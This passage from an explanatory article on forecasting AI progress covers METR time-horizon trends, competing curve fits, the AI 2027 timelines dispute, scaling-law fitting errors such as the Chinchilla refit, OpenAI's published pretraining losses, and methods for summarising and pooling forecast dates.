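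Fitting a curve to raw minutes also gives the newest systems nearly all the influence over the fit. Suppose a curve estimates GPT-2's two-second horizon as 20 seconds and GPT-5's 137-minute horizon as 110 minutes. The GPT-2 estimate is wrong by a factor of ten and the GPT-5 estimate is 20% too low, but their squared errors are 0.09 and 729. Measured in doublings, the GPT-2 error is about ten times the GPT-5 error (3.3 against 0.3).

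An S-curve can therefore score well when error is measured in minutes and still describe most of the history badly. For example, a logistic with a ceiling of 200 minutes and a turning point on 6 June 2025 that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 11 seconds. METR measured 5.4 minutes on the same tasks. The curve is too low by nearly five doublings, but that is only about five minutes, so it hardly affects the score. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's attempt at an S-curve in 2025 put the turning point far in the future.

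Ge and colleagues don't give a figure for their ceiling, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. Grok 4, which came out a month after the turning point, had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes according to tdo. The curve was then a little above half its ceiling, so the ceiling was probably a little over three hours.

Later systems' horizons rose well past this S-curve's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, which is above the ceiling, although the ceiling fell within its confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and the low end of its interval was 5.3 hours. METR measured Opus 4.6 on its newer suite, where GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by 55% would put it at about five hours, still below the low end of Opus 4.6's interval.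 In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, because there were too few systems to hold any out. They call the comparison of errors "not fair", since they fitted the curves by minimising different quantities. They also say that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats that aim.

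### Exponential growth from a series of S-curves

The paper's second argument has held up better. Ge and colleagues suggest that METR's trend combines two technologies, each with its own S-curve. One is the base language model, and the other is training it to reason at length before answering. They multiply the two:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each part contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for systems without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's data and estimated that progress on base models passed its turning point in November 2024 and that progress on reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

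They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially until the first component reaches its turning point, then more slowly as each component levels off, and hardly at all after the last one has. A long exponential trend can therefore come entirely from technologies that each stop improving. For example, if a new technique arrives every year, multiplies horizons by eight over that year, and then adds nothing more, horizons double every four months for as long as new techniques keep coming.

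The data support this two-part curve only weakly. Its average squared error was 204, compared with 2,875 for a version in which both parts grew exponentially. But Ge and colleagues fitted both versions to passes and failures on individual tasks and then measured the errors in minutes, so one large overestimate for a recent system could explain much of the difference. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the assumption that the technologies' effects multiply.

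The slowdown forecast for the second half of 2026 has not appeared so far. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found capabilities still improving rapidly, but a few months is too short to rule out a gradual flattening. The limits on reinforcement learning that *METR Time Horizons* points to could also plausibly cause a slowdown. The choice between an exponential and an S-curve then depends on whether another technique of similar importance arrives in time, which Ge and colleagues say the horizon data can't show.

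### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes a fairer comparison, because Moss fitted every curve to the same task results in the same way. Moss used Bayesian methods to fit four curves for the ability of AI systems over time. These were a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve. Ability is close to the logarithm of the horizon, so this S-curve, which puts a ceiling on ability, differs from the one that Ge and colleagues fitted to horizons measured in minutes.

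Moss scored each curve by how well it should predict a result left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss treats as a tie. The forecasts are further apart:

| Growth in ability | Mean date for a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Mean date for a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
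| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling give one-month dates that span ten months and 125-year dates that span 31 months. Each interval assumes that its own curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve is right. Moss adds that the intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as known.

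The power law could have bent downwards, but it bent upwards when fitted to the data, which is mild evidence against a slowdown. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a date estimated from the data. The estimate barely differed from the range Moss had assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

Most of these results come from METR's newer suite, which lacks the oldest systems. Kwa pointed out in a comment that some of the curves would probably fit poorly if extended back to 2019, and guessed that the straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit best over the whole period. Moss then added the older systems and again found nearly equal scores, this time within about three points of each other. The older data contain a visible kink that no smooth curve follows well.

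The tie is partly a result of the test. Leaving out one result at a time measures how well a curve fills gaps in past data, but a forecaster needs to know how well it predicts future systems. Epoch AI tested eight curves on that directly, but could not identify one kind of acceleration either.

### What shrinking doublings do to a forecast

Many superexponential forecasts assume that each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

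**T × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r) months**

With T = 4 and r = 0.9, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, so the first four take 4, 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months. The table starts from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. A horizon of 125 working years, at 2,004 hours per year, is about 14.3 doublings away.

| Target | Doublings | Each takes 10% less time | Constant four months | Each takes 10% more time |
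|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | 13 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| One working year | 7.4 | 22 months | 30 months | 41 months |
| 125 working years | 14.3 | 31 months | 57 months | 117 months |
| Infinite horizon | No limit | 40 months | Never | Never |

Counting from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the three forecasts put a 125-year horizon in September 2028, November 2030 and November 2035. They use the same current horizon and first doubling but differ in their assumptions about later doublings. For the one-month target, those assumptions matter less than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time, which moves the date by a year.

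As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches T ÷ (1 − r), which is 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. The horizon doubles infinitely many times before then, so this is a form of hyperbolic growth. The limit is very sensitive to r. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the limit moves from 40 months to 80.

METR's data don't determine r. From GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, horizons doubled 14.4 times in 84 months. At least two simple histories match that:

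- Each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, and the next will take four months. The 14.4 doublings would then have taken 87 months.
- Doublings took seven months until April 2024 and four months afterwards. They would then have taken 84 months.

Both histories reproduce the time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 to within three months. But if doubling times keep shrinking by 5%, the horizon reaches 125 years in August 2029 and becomes infinite in late 2032. If they stay at four months, it reaches 125 years in November 2030 and never becomes infinite.

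### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines

In April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project published a forecast of when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking about 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to a constant doubling time and to doublings that each took 10% less time than the one before, and less weight to slower growth.

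The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. By the formula above, the horizon in the shrinking version reaches infinity after 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in that calculation, so changing it would not change the date. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with 15 nanoseconds in place of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The original forecast also treated the 10% shrinkage as certain, although it was one of the most important parameters.

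titotal then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three parameters, and they were almost indistinguishable over the period with data. One was the *AI 2027* formula with doublings 8.4% shorter each time, which gave an infinite horizon by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data points to trust. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, and one, an S-curve with an arbitrary ceiling of ten hours, never got there.

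Several other criticisms concerned the construction of the forecast:

- Even the "exponential" version accelerated, because the simulation added a growing speed-up from AI doing AI research.
- Run backwards, the simulation implied that AI had sped up progress since 2022 by much more than one of the forecasters had estimated.
- The forecasters had cited shorter delays between training a system and releasing it as a reason to expect acceleration. titotal pointed out that shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is, because release dates get closer together than the advances behind them.
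- A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the simulation.

Critics judged the forecast by the four-hour horizon that the graph showed for the end of 2025, and new systems fell short of it. But with the forecast's central values, the shrinking-doublings formula gives only about an hour for that date, before any speed-up from AI research. For February 2026 it gives 78 minutes, while constant doublings of 4.5 months give 70. METR measured about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. That result counts against the graph, but it can't show which of the two curves is more accurate, because they were only eight minutes apart.

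In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted some of this criticism. They dropped the argument about release delays and traced the model's poor results when run backward largely to a bug. Fixing the bug alone would have moved the median date by nine months. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

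They also agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence that doubling times are shrinking. But they said they should have given that possibility more weight, for reasons that don't depend on the data.

Their main reason is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers ever build such a system, horizons must grow faster than exponentially before then. Kwa and colleagues made the same argument in METR's 2025 paper.

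The argument depends on what counts as success. METR measures the share of attempts that succeed, so an AI system as reliable as METR's human participants would have a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes. The original forecast acknowledged this problem. In the reply, Lifland considers a system so much better than people that its success rate never falls below 80%, and thinks this more likely than a rate that eventually drops. That is plausible for a vastly superhuman system. But it doesn't establish when doubling times start to shrink, and horizons could grow at a steady pace until shortly before such a system arrives.

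Their other reason is that long projects need skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and a system that learns these well enough for a three-month project may already have most of what it needs for a six-month one. titotal expects the reverse, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. An amateur might finish a week-long job by following tutorials but would need experience for a year-long one.

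Neither side has much evidence about tasks that long. Lifland tried to estimate the difficulty of doublings from experience with coding projects, without checking what the answers implied for the forecast. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years implied 30%, which Lifland rejected as too aggressive, partly because it fits the past badly. Nguyen and Fithian made the only direct measurement, but it covers much shorter tasks. They found that the doublings after 30 minutes were harder than the ones just before.

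The reply answers the nanosecond objection well. If doublings get easier as systems become more capable, the doubling time depends on the horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each earlier doubling takes longer by the same rule, the first would take 16 years and the infinite horizon would be 163 years away. This removes the absurd result, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right figure.

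### One parameter in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which extrapolates horizons against effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) instead of time. Suppose a horizon doubles three times with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the horizon doubles every four months. If that growth slows to tenfold every two years, the horizon doubles every eight months, even though capability still depends on compute in the same way.

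This separates three reasons the trend could bend. Limits on chips, energy, investment or recruitment could slow the growth of effective compute and bend the trend down. AI systems that speed up AI research could bend it up. Each doubling could also require a smaller increase in effective compute as horizons lengthen. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor controls this third effect. It works like r in the formula above, with compute in place of months. The forecasters set its median at 0.92, which means each doubling needs an increase 8% smaller (on a logarithmic scale) than the one before.

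The revised forecast put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from a better treatment of how AI speeds up research, and the forecasters say that modelling improvements changed their views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's parameters, the median was late 2030. Lifland then moved it to mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

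In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa reports that changing the doubling difficulty growth factor alone moves the forecast date of the first Automated Coder, a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff, between 2028 and 2050. Kwa accepts the argument that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, but says there is little data on how strongly superexponential the growth will be.

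METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a similar range, 2028 to 2049, and objects to letting a forecast depend so heavily on time horizons. Its model has eight parameters instead of 33, which makes the assumptions easier to inspect and reduces the risk of overfitting. The forecasters defend the larger model by arguing that compute, research automation and changing difficulty all affect the date, so leaving one out amounts to assuming a value for it. Both points are fair, but neither model can estimate the difficulty of year-long tasks from measurements of tasks that take hours.

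### What more data could settle

The recent growth rate, about one doubling every four months, is the best-measured part of these forecasts. Data can rule out a ceiling once systems pass it, as Opus 4.6 passed the one that Ge and colleagues fitted. A ceiling far above the best current system remains possible, because growth well below a ceiling still looks exponential.

Shrinking doubling times should eventually be detectable too. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon after a year is only 31% longer than with constant doubling times. After 18 months it is 2.3 times as long, a difference larger than METR's usual margin of error for a single system. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead, a gap of that size takes more than two years to appear. Measuring many systems would make the difference detectable sooner, but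 uncertainty about the length of the first doubling would delay detection.

Such a test needs consistent measurements throughout, which METR can't easily provide while systems keep becoming too capable for its tasks to measure. The newest tasks are also more open-ended, and Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. If longer tasks more often have these problems, each doubling could be harder to achieve than the last, contrary to the argument about planning skills.

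Evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research could narrow the range sooner than time horizons do, but only if it shows how the speed-up changes over time. If AI doubles the pace of progress once, a four-month doubling time becomes two months and growth is still exponential. For growth to be superexponential, the speed-up has to keep increasing as AI systems improve. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before fits either case. Repeating the assessment at Anthropic would show whether the speed-up is still increasing.

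## Fitting scaling laws

Before paying for a large training run, a developer trains many small networks, fits a curve that relates their performance to the computing power used, and extends the curve to the planned run. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. Forecasters use them to estimate what more computing power will achieve, but an assumption about one constant in the formula can change the estimate by a factor of 30.

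### Loss and its floor

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The negative logarithm is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for a probability of 10%. A model with an average loss of 2.00 typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5%.

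The simplest scaling law is

**L = E + A ÷ C^α**

L is the loss, C is the computing power (compute) used in training, and A and α are constants estimated from the data. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, even a perfect predictor can't be sure what name a novelist will give the next character.

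Compute reduces only the part of the loss above E. Lowering the loss from L1 to L2 therefore means multiplying compute by

((L1 − E) ÷ (L2 − E))^(1/α)

Nobody can observe E directly, so analysts infer it from how quickly improvements shrink. The table, which holds α fixed at 0.15, shows why E matters.

| Assumed E | Extra compute to go from 2.00 to 1.95 | Extra compute to go from 1.95 to 1.90 |
|---|---|---|
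| 1.7 | 3.4 times | 4.4 times |
| 1.8 | 6.8 times | 15 times |
| 1.9 | 100 times | No amount is enough |

If compute grows tenfold a year, the first improvement takes about six months when E is 1.7 and two years when E is 1.9.

In a real fit, the estimates of E and α tend to rise or fall together, because a higher floor E combined with a larger exponent α can produce almost the same curve over the observed range. Suppose the largest training run so far used 100 times as much compute as the smallest, and the loss fell from 2.30 to 2.00 over that range. A curve with E = 1.7 and α = 0.15 passes through both points, and so does one with E = 1.8 and α = 0.20. The two curves differ by at most about 0.01 between those points. But reaching a loss of 1.85 would take about 100 times the compute of the largest run on the first curve, and about 1,100 times on the second.

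### What went wrong with the Chinchilla fit

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more training text. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their formula splits the compute term in two:

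L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways. They trained networks of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, compared networks of different sizes at the same compute, and fitted the formula to all the results. The first two methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter, and the team used that ratio to train Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which would have meant a network of about 37 billion parameters with Chinchilla's compute.

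In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the third method. They didn't have the data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the original paper, where each dot's position gave the network size and compute and its colour gave the loss. They left out five runs that had unusually high losses and used very little text for the size of the network. When they fitted the same formula to the rest, they got different constants.

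| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| Network-size exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Growth of the best network size with compute (exponent) | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| 80% interval for that exponent | 0.454 to 0.455 | about 0.49 to 0.54 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

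Rounding was the less important of the original fit's two faults. The paper gave the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source file contain a more precise value, 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13% too large.

The more important fault was in the software. To find the best constants, Hoffmann and colleagues minimised a measure of error that penalises large misses less heavily than squaring them would. They averaged this measure over the training runs when they should have summed it. The sum and the average have the same minimum, but an optimiser stops when further steps bring too little improvement, and averaging over 400 runs makes every improvement 400 times smaller. The search therefore stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed this explanation.

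Early stopping also explains the very narrow confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, but each search stopped close to where it had started, so the estimates were all similar. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The size of a fitting error is a poor guide to its consequences. Restoring the missing digits closed 87% of the gap in log-likelihood between the printed fit and the corrected one, and most of the visible misfit disappeared. But the small remaining gap accounted for the difference between 70 and 20 tokens per parameter. It also affects forecasts of the loss. If a developer always uses the best balance of model size and training text, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 88 times more compute with the original constants and 49 times with the corrected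 ones.

The practical advice survived because it also rested on the other two methods. A later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), confirmed it under various changes to the analysis. The loss floor, E, is much less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, and even an error that small can greatly change a compute forecast. With α fixed at 0.15, reducing the loss from 2.00 to 1.95 takes 6 times as much compute if E is one standard error below the estimate (1.79) and 15 times as much if it is one above (1.85).

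Readers can catch such mistakes only if papers describe their methods, and most don't describe them well enough. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling laws. Of these, 45 fitted a power law like the ones above, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result. The paper also varied the formula, training setup and fitting method on real training runs, and found that the conclusions changed easily. It offers a checklist for reporting, but no method for ensuring a good fit, because none is known.

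How a variable is defined can also affect a fitted scaling law. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using much more of any extra compute for larger networks than Hoffmann and colleagues did. Later researchers traced part of the disagreement to the 2020 paper's parameter count, which left out embedding parameters. These turn tokens into numbers the network can process and make up a large share of a small network's parameters.

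### Fits that agree until they are extended

Some uncertainty would have remained even with a perfect optimiser. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for sets of constants that fit the data almost equally well but give different forecasts. They call the existence of such sets the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

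Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that fitted simulated data with errors within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest training run, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei then applied the standard method from the Chinchilla paper to four real sets of training runs, and searched for other curves that fitted each set at least as well as the one the method produced. Those curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

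Some of the disagreement on real data came from poor optimisation. The standard method's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei's version of the method averages the errors and uses the optimiser's default settings, so it may also have stopped early. The simulated example is better evidence that the data don't determine the answer, because both of its curves were close to the best fit.

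Their remedy is an algorithm that divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and discards a box once it can prove the box contains no near-best fit. The remaining boxes give the full range of forecasts from near-best fits. That range still depends on the formula being right, and a different formula can also change the forecast.

*Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula, which adds separate terms for network size and data, with one that links the two terms. When fitted to a full grid of training runs, both formulas explained over 99% of the variation in loss and had similar errors on the most distant extrapolations. When fitted to an L-shaped subset of the grid, Chinchilla's formula still explained 95% of the variation, but its error on those extrapolations was about six times that of the other formula. The percentage of variation explained is therefore a poor guide to how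 well a scaling law extrapolates. A better test is to fit the formula to the smaller runs and check its predictions against the largest ones.

### From loss to benchmark score

To forecast an AI system's capabilities, an analyst needs a second curve that links loss to a benchmark score. Common choices are a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve that rises from the score for random guessing to a ceiling.

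Suppose three small language models take a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Their losses are 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, and they score 30%, 34% and 40%. Each of these curves fits all three scores to within a percentage point:

- A straight line predicts a score of 50% at a loss of 1.8.
- An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts 60%.
- A curve on which the score above guessing grows exponentially predicts 71%. At a loss of 1.7 it predicts an impossible 104%.

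In this example, the choice of linking curve affects the forecast score more than the choice of scaling law. At 100 times the compute of the largest run, the two scaling laws with floors of 1.7 and 1.8 give losses of 1.85 and 1.88. On the S-curve, that difference changes the score by about three percentage points. Changing the linking curve changes the score by about 12 points at a loss of 1.85 and about 9 points at 1.88.

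In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published results to see how often the second step works. They found that benchmark scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that small, seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. The failures depend partly on which tasks an analyst picks, because there is no trend to extend if every small language model scores at the level of guessing.

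The token-by-token method of Patel and colleagues showed that better measurements help, but such methods work best within one family of language models trained in the same way. When training methods change, models with the same loss can have very different abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap corresponds to more than four doublings of METR's time horizon. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so isn't reflected in the pretraining loss.

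In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast the relationship between loss and capability changes, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version, adjusted it for differences in tokenization, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the Epoch score from the loss and the release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

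At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open systems improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress would have happened without any improvement in loss. A forecaster who assumed a fixed link between loss and scores would miss that half. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed systems. The 90% applies to scores used in the fit, not to new ones.

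### Did OpenAI's loss fall seven times faster?

Developers rarely publish their losses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a system that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

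Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which used these data to plot loss against release date. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year until then and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal system out of the fit.

The calculation uses the loss itself, without subtracting the floor E, but this choice doesn't create the acceleration. If the scaling law holds and compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last, so even a steady fall would have been faster than the law predicts. Measuring progress by the logarithm of the loss above E makes the ratio larger, because the recent falls happened closer to the floor. With a floor of 0.6 and typical losses of 0.90 before the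 break and 0.84 after it, the ratio would be about 9.

The floor matters much more for how much progress a fall in loss represents. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki acknowledges. The table converts two falls in loss into equivalent increases in compute, again with α at 0.15.

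| Assumed E | From 0.91 (GPT-4) to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 21 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 82 times | 46 times |

Better algorithms can account for part of such an increase, so these figures don't show how much hardware OpenAI used. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If they fell on a smooth curve, the break in February 2026 would reflect a sudden increase in compute, and whether the new trend continued would depend on how long OpenAI could keep adding more.

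The ratio is very sensitive to where the earlier line starts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Most of the earlier line's slope therefore comes from its first few months. If the line started with GPT-4, and loss fell by 0.02 between then and GPT-5.2, the earlier rate would be 0.007 a year and the ratio would be more than 20. If loss didn't fall, the ratio would be infinite. The recent rate of 0.156 a year is more informative than the ratio because it doesn't require dividing by a number close to zero.

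That rate comes from only about nine months of releases, which may not be typical. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. A system code-named Spud, from around March 2026, fits the timing. gw thinks METR should have treated this catch-up as the default explanation.

If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide to future progress than either slope. Just over three years at METR's slower rate and nine months at the faster one add up to a fall of 0.19 in four years, or 0.047 a year. At that average rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 18 months, compared with five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the old one. The catch-up explanation is plausible, but we can't distinguish it from a lasting change of pace from the OpenAI data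 alone.

Another developer's losses could help. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's curve in December. If the two companies use different text and tokens, their losses aren't directly comparable, but we can still compare the timing of any break. If Anthropic's curve broke in the same months, a backlog specific to OpenAI would be a less likely explanation.

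The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how text is split into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so longer tokens raise it even if prediction is equally good. If the same text takes 1,000 tokens under one system and 900 under the other, a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 1.00. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress after GPT-4, making the earlier line too flat and the ratio too high.

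Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because OpenAI says it had little held-out data. Another objection is that recent systems train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general progress. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, because they changed little when web text or other writing replaced code, but they cover only open systems.

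Even if the acceleration in loss is real, capabilities may not be improving seven times faster. The ECI and METR's own composite index, the MCI, show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The opposite happened around 2024, when the ECI began rising faster while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can explain that earlier mismatch. METR's researchers suggest that the recent one arises because AI systems differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

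## Summarising and pooling forecast dates

Forecasters are unsure how fast AI will progress, so each has a range of dates in mind, with the late dates further from the middle than the early ones. Suppose a target is ten doublings away, and growth of one, two or three doublings a year is equally likely. The wait is then 10, 5 or 3.3 years. Slower growth adds five years to the middle figure, while faster growth saves less than two. Choosing a growth curve with a ceiling can extend the range even later, because the curve may never reach the target.

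People often reduce a forecast's range of dates to a single year, and a survey also has to combine the ranges of many forecasters. Either step can move the published date by years, or by decades in one large survey of AI researchers.

### Mode, median and mean

- The mode is the most likely date.
- The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.
- The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities.

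When the late tail is long, the mode usually comes first and the mean last. Suppose a forecaster's median wait is five years from the start of 2027, and the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Then

mode = median × e^(−s²) and mean = median × e^(s²/2)

If s is 1, the mode is 1.8 years away, in late 2028, the median is at the start of 2032, and the mean is 8.2 years away, in early 2035. The most likely calendar year is 2028, but its chance is only 13%, and there is an 82% chance that the event comes after 2028.

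If the forecaster also thinks there is a 20% chance that the event never happens, the mean is undefined, because "never" has no date to average. The median is still defined as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%. In this example, it moves from the start of 2032 to late 2033.

Some surveys deal with "never" by asking for a date assuming the event happens. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a median 80% chance that most members of its panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, their median year for it is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The post's heading gives 2050 without this condition. Multiplying by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because it multiplies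 medians of separate answers.

### Pooling three forecasters

Suppose three forecasters have medians of 2028, 2032 and 2060. The mean of the medians is 2040 and the median of the medians is 2032.

Neither figure reflects how sure each forecaster is. To take that into account, an analyst can average the three probabilities for each year and find the year when the average reaches 50%. That year is the median of the pooled distribution, and it can fall before or after 2032 even if the three forecasters' medians stay the same.

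| Forecaster's median | Case 1: chance by 2036 | Case 2: chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 75% | 90% |
| 2032 | 70% | 30% |
| 2060 | 5% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Suppose two forecasters have median dates of 2028 and 2060. In one case, the first forecaster is unsure and leaves a 25% chance of a date after 2036, and the pooled median is 2036. In another, the first forecaster is confident, the second is unsure enough to allow a 30% chance by 2030, and the pooled median is 2030.

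### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

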